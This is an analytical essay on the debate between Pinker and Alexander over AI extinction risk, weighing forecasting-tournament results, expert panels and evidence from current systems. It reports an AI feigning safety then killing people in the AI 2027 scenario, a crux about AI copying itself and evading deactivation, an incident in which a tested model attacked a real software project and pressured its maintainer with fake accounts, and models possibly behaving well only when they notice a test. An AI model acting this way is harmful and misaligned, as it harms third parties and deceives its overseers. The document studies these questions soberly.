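Steven Pinker has spent the autumn arguing with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, about the reasons for fearing advanced AI. Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) he accepted that AI has real dangers but suggested that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In November he published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), named after Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war. It opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which an AI pretends to be safe, cures most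 diseases and then kills almost everybody with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

He also remarks that the authors once considered 2027 the most likely year, and that it was then about six weeks away. In the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, though his remark could be read to mean that they expected extinction in 2027. Shermer's notes for a podcast with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), list more of the questions at issue, including whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where the precise-sounding odds come from. Both concern the support for a belief, and an answer to either could change somebody's estimate.

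Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system solves some problems better than others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that if this continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. That is a good answer to Pinker's point about uneven abilities, since a rough measure is enough to show that something is increasing. It does not answer his point about experiment, because a machine that reasons much better than people may still have to wait for a chemical to react or a patient to recover. Rapid discoveries in fields that depend on slow experiments would count against this limit, while progress confined to mathematics and programming, where a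 machine can check its own answers within seconds, would be consistent with it.

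## Whether the beliefs change with evidence

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people to debate the risks of AI in private for eight weeks. Eleven were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents commit to describing each other's views fairly and agreeing on what evidence would change them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the two groups' views changed very little.

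### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on particular risks. All 11 had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in a tournament the year before. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Everybody estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's position.

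The median estimate in the worried group fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried people lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Much of even this small movement was due to outside events. Three of the six worried people said they lowered their estimates because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of those three went from 60% to 30%. Another of the six had learned more about how often animal species died out after humans appeared.

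The three who reacted to the news were treating their belief as a risk judgement. Their estimates depended partly on how governments would respond, and fell when the response looked better than they had expected. The debate offered few new facts about how governments would respond.

Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the lack of agreement. When the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave very similar lists. The sceptics also typically spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group, so two explanations offered for other sceptics don't fit them. Alexander had suggested that many people in the earlier tournament had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and Field suspected that much scepticism among AI experts comes from not knowing the research. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the sceptics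 in this project may still have lacked a deeper understanding that takes longer than eight weeks to acquire.

Opponents in other disputes seldom convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. The sample was only 29 scholars from 13 projects, and all of them had completed their projects, so the true rate of persuasion may be lower. A failure to agree is therefore weak evidence that either side in the AI dispute is unusually dogmatic.

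### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and preferred ones that events would settle by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks that some event is 20% likely. If the event happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should average out at the present one, and they do:

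(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

Anyone who expects to become less worried on average should lower their estimate now. But this person's estimate will certainly move, either down by 18.8 percentage points or up by 4.7. In a matching example, a sceptic at 1% would go to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. On the study's measure, the worried person's crux is about 5% as useful as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur, and the sceptic's is about 10% as useful. At least half of each group had a question roughly that useful, so at least half could name findings that would change their minds.

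It was much harder to find one event that would bring the two groups together. The best candidate was whether METR or a similar testing group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried person at 22.9%, who are 22.7 points apart. If testers find these abilities, the sceptic will hardly move and the worried person will go to 30.5%, so the gap will widen to about 30.3 points. If they don't, the worried person will fall to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to 19.2. The sceptic gave such a finding a 15% chance and the worried person 31.5%, which the study combined into about 22%:

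(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) ≈ 21.6

The expected gap is about one point smaller than today's 22.7 points, a reduction of roughly 5%. A single crux is unlikely to reduce the gap by much more, partly because neither person can expect to change their own estimate on average. If both had thought the finding equally likely, the expected gap would have stayed the same. It shrinks only because they disagree about what testers will find. The actual change would be much larger than the expected one, since the gap would grow by a third after one answer and shrink by about 15% after the other.

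For both groups, the most informative question for 2030 was about the opinions of people like themselves. For the sceptics, it was whether the typical superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own estimates had halved. If they did, the worried group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question would not change their estimates at all.

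These answers might reflect deference, or participants may have reasoned that if people whose judgement they trust changed their minds, those people must have seen good evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, though their study couldn't separate the two. Critics often suspect the AI safety community of deferring to its leading figures, and these answers are as much reason to suspect superforecasters of deferring to one another.

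The participants considered whether AI would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems by 2030. That question seems to have been answered in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis, which is in the set, was proved with AI assistance. The sceptics had given a success by 2030 a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. Neither group thought it would change the risk of catastrophe much. The worried group's median estimate of that risk would be 20% after a success and about 24% without one, while the sceptics' would be 0.12% after a success and 0.10% without. By both groups' own estimates, the proof therefore does little to vindicate either.

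However, people are not very reliable at predicting their own future opinions. Asked to assume that AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the worried group gave a median estimate of 37% after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%, below their starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Worried participants also tended to say that new policies would not change their estimates much, although policy news had changed the estimates of three of them.

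### Different assumptions about how the world changes

Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried at 88%. Their different worldviews led them to different conclusions from this forecast. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. The worried pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and thought many things would have to go right for humans to survive.

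The choice of starting point can decide the answer. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 97%:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

Evidence about a single step would change the result of either calculation, but it would not show which one to use. The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics doubted that such arguments predict much, and wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things.

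Much of the disagreement was about timing. A participant suggested asking about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives each group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of them. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period.

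| Period | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

People who expect a 30% chance of disaster are sceptics only in a limited sense, and one of them remarked that even a 1% risk is high. Still, the two groups agree only in part. The sceptics put the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 at 0.02%, while the other group put it at 12%. No one has a record of accurate forecasts 80 years ahead, let alone a thousand, and most research on forecasting skill covers predictions of up to two years.

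With only 11 people on each side, one or two individuals could shift a median noticeably. The organisers also chose participants because their views differed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, referred many of the worried participants, and others came through the wider effective altruism community. These participants may have had more friends and colleagues who shared their view, and so more to lose by changing it, than worried engineers with no such connections. The study is good evidence that informed people can understand each other and still disagree, but it can't show how stubborn worried people or sceptics are in general.

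### The tournament, scored three years later

The sceptics had come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

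The participants also made short-range forecasts, and 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
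| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the experts' advantage is probably much closer to the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities, about 2.5.

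This gives the worried some support. The sceptics were calm partly because they expected powerful AI to develop and spread slowly, and AI has developed faster than they expected. Anyone who relied on slow progress should now worry more. But the scores don't show what a much more capable system would do, or whether people could control it. Some sceptics argued mainly that killing everyone is extremely difficult, and a mathematics competition provides little evidence about that.

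The experts were not better forecasters in general. They expected "green" hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, which would make their forecasts look good on AI and too optimistic on hydrogen. Overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups performed equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

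Neither group did well enough for its forecasts about the year 2100 to deserve much trust. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Accuracy on the scored short-range questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-range risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at predicting extinction. The result does not prove them right, since a score that also covers hydrogen and nuclear weapons might not reveal a person's skill at forecasting AI. But neither the worried nor the sceptical can cite the tournament's best forecasters in support of their view.

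More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of progress, but that will again not settle whether AI can be controlled.

### How an expert panel changed its forecasts

Surveys that question different people each time can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. The institute therefore also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

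The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them shrank by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, though nobody had set out to persuade them. Presumably both groups had watched AI improve, and the superforecasters, who had expected less, moved further, as people should when events turn out closer to what the other group predicted.

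Most individuals changed their answers very little, however. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. Those who lowered their forecasts may still have been responding to evidence, if they had expected even faster progress. The panel may also still be underestimating AI. METR measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. Experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open.

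A higher forecast of AI's importance doesn't imply a higher forecast of danger, since agriculture was important without threatening extinction. The panel considered danger separately between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

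| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is much less alarming than Hubinger's similar figure, which was for the death of everyone within a decade. The 10% estimate covers the rest of the century, assumes rapid progress, and includes a disaster that kills one person in ten.

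These forecasts give the experts a reason to change their minds soon. Suppose one of them accepts both figures for 2100, thinks that no other scenario is possible and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. The overall risk is then 4%:

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%

By 2030 this expert will know which scenario came true, and should then revise their estimate to either 10% or 2%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one.

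People who think extinction is very unlikely can still expect AI to do serious harm. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public.

### What existing AI systems show

Some of the evidence comes from AI systems themselves. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) looked for signs of the sequence that Good and Bostrom had described. As of the end of November 2025, he had found no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness that a machine had developed by itself, and no dangerous misalignment that resisted correction. El Louadi concluded that fear of extinction mainly serves as an "ideological distraction" from the power of large technology companies.

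That conclusion is about the belief's function, and it would not follow even if all three phenomena were missing. The factual claims should be assessed separately. El Louadi argues that human researchers devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025, and that attempts at self-improvement produced small gains and then levelled off. These observations are evidence against the expectation of a self-sustaining loop by 2025.

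Two of the paper's other arguments are much weaker. El Louadi points out that spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach the top. El Louadi also presents a smooth line of progress as evidence that AI has not begun to speed up its own development. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power and an established formula linking computing power to performance, so it would have looked the same even if AI had started to discover better methods.

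El Louadi adds that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. How much more depends on when they expected one. Suppose somebody gave a 50% chance that AI would eventually improve itself explosively, but only a 10% chance that this would have begun by 2025 even if it was going to happen at all. Seeing nothing by 2025 should lower the estimate only to about 47%:

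(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

In November 2026, METR published an estimate, based on internal data at Anthropic, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and late 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. This contradicts the view that AI contributes nothing important to its own progress. It also bears on Good's prediction, which would have been weakened if AI had done a growing share of the research and progress had not sped up.

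But an increase in speed is not yet an explosion. Imagine that one improvement takes 12 months. If each later improvement takes half as long as the one before, ten of them will fit into about two years. If the speed doubles once and then stays the same, the same ten will take five and a half years:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … ≈ 24 months

12 + (9 × 6) = 66 months

METR's estimate fits both patterns, and people still direct the work. Several more measurements, each showing that the latest gain had brought the next one closer, would be much better evidence of a runaway process. Anthropic also withheld much of the evidence METR relied on, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement for now.

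In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described an incident that is more relevant than speed to what an AI would do with its abilities. During one of the institute's tests, an Anthropic model with internet access attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When researchers repeated the scenario, telling the model that the target was real did not make it attack less often, although in separate conversations it often described such an attack as harmful.

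Some of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration argued that deception would disadvantage an AI, that people would notice it, and that training on human writing would tend to give a machine human values. The incident is evidence against relying on the last argument, because a model can describe human values well and still act against them. It also supports the worried group's prediction that an agent may deceive people when this helps it complete a task. But people did discover what had happened, as the sceptics expected.

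The incident does not settle the collaboration's best shared crux, because attacking a software project is different from copying oneself, acquiring resources and escaping deactivation. The study's list of power-seeking behaviour included hacking and manipulating people, but the question that used this list also required the developers to try to disable or destroy the system afterwards. El Louadi's claim about misalignment that resists correction also still holds in part, since newer models attacked less often.

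Misbehaviour in tests supports claims about superintelligence only to the extent that the same causes would operate in a far more capable system. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the incident shows what the model could do without them, and much less about how often it would do so in ordinary use. Suppose such an incident had a 90% chance of occurring if people would eventually lose control of a superintelligence, and a 60% chance if they would not, because imperfect systems misbehave for many reasons. It should then raise an estimate of 10% to about 14%, and one of 0.1% to only 0.15%:

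(1 ÷ 9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.167, or a probability of about 14%

(1 ÷ 999) × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.0015, or a probability of about 0.15%

Good behaviour in tests needs the same caution. The newer models that attacked less often also remarked more often that they seemed to be in a test. They may be safer, or they may have learned to behave well when a situation looks artificial. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by comparing the models' behaviour in tests with records of their ordinary work, where tasks are less likely to look staged.
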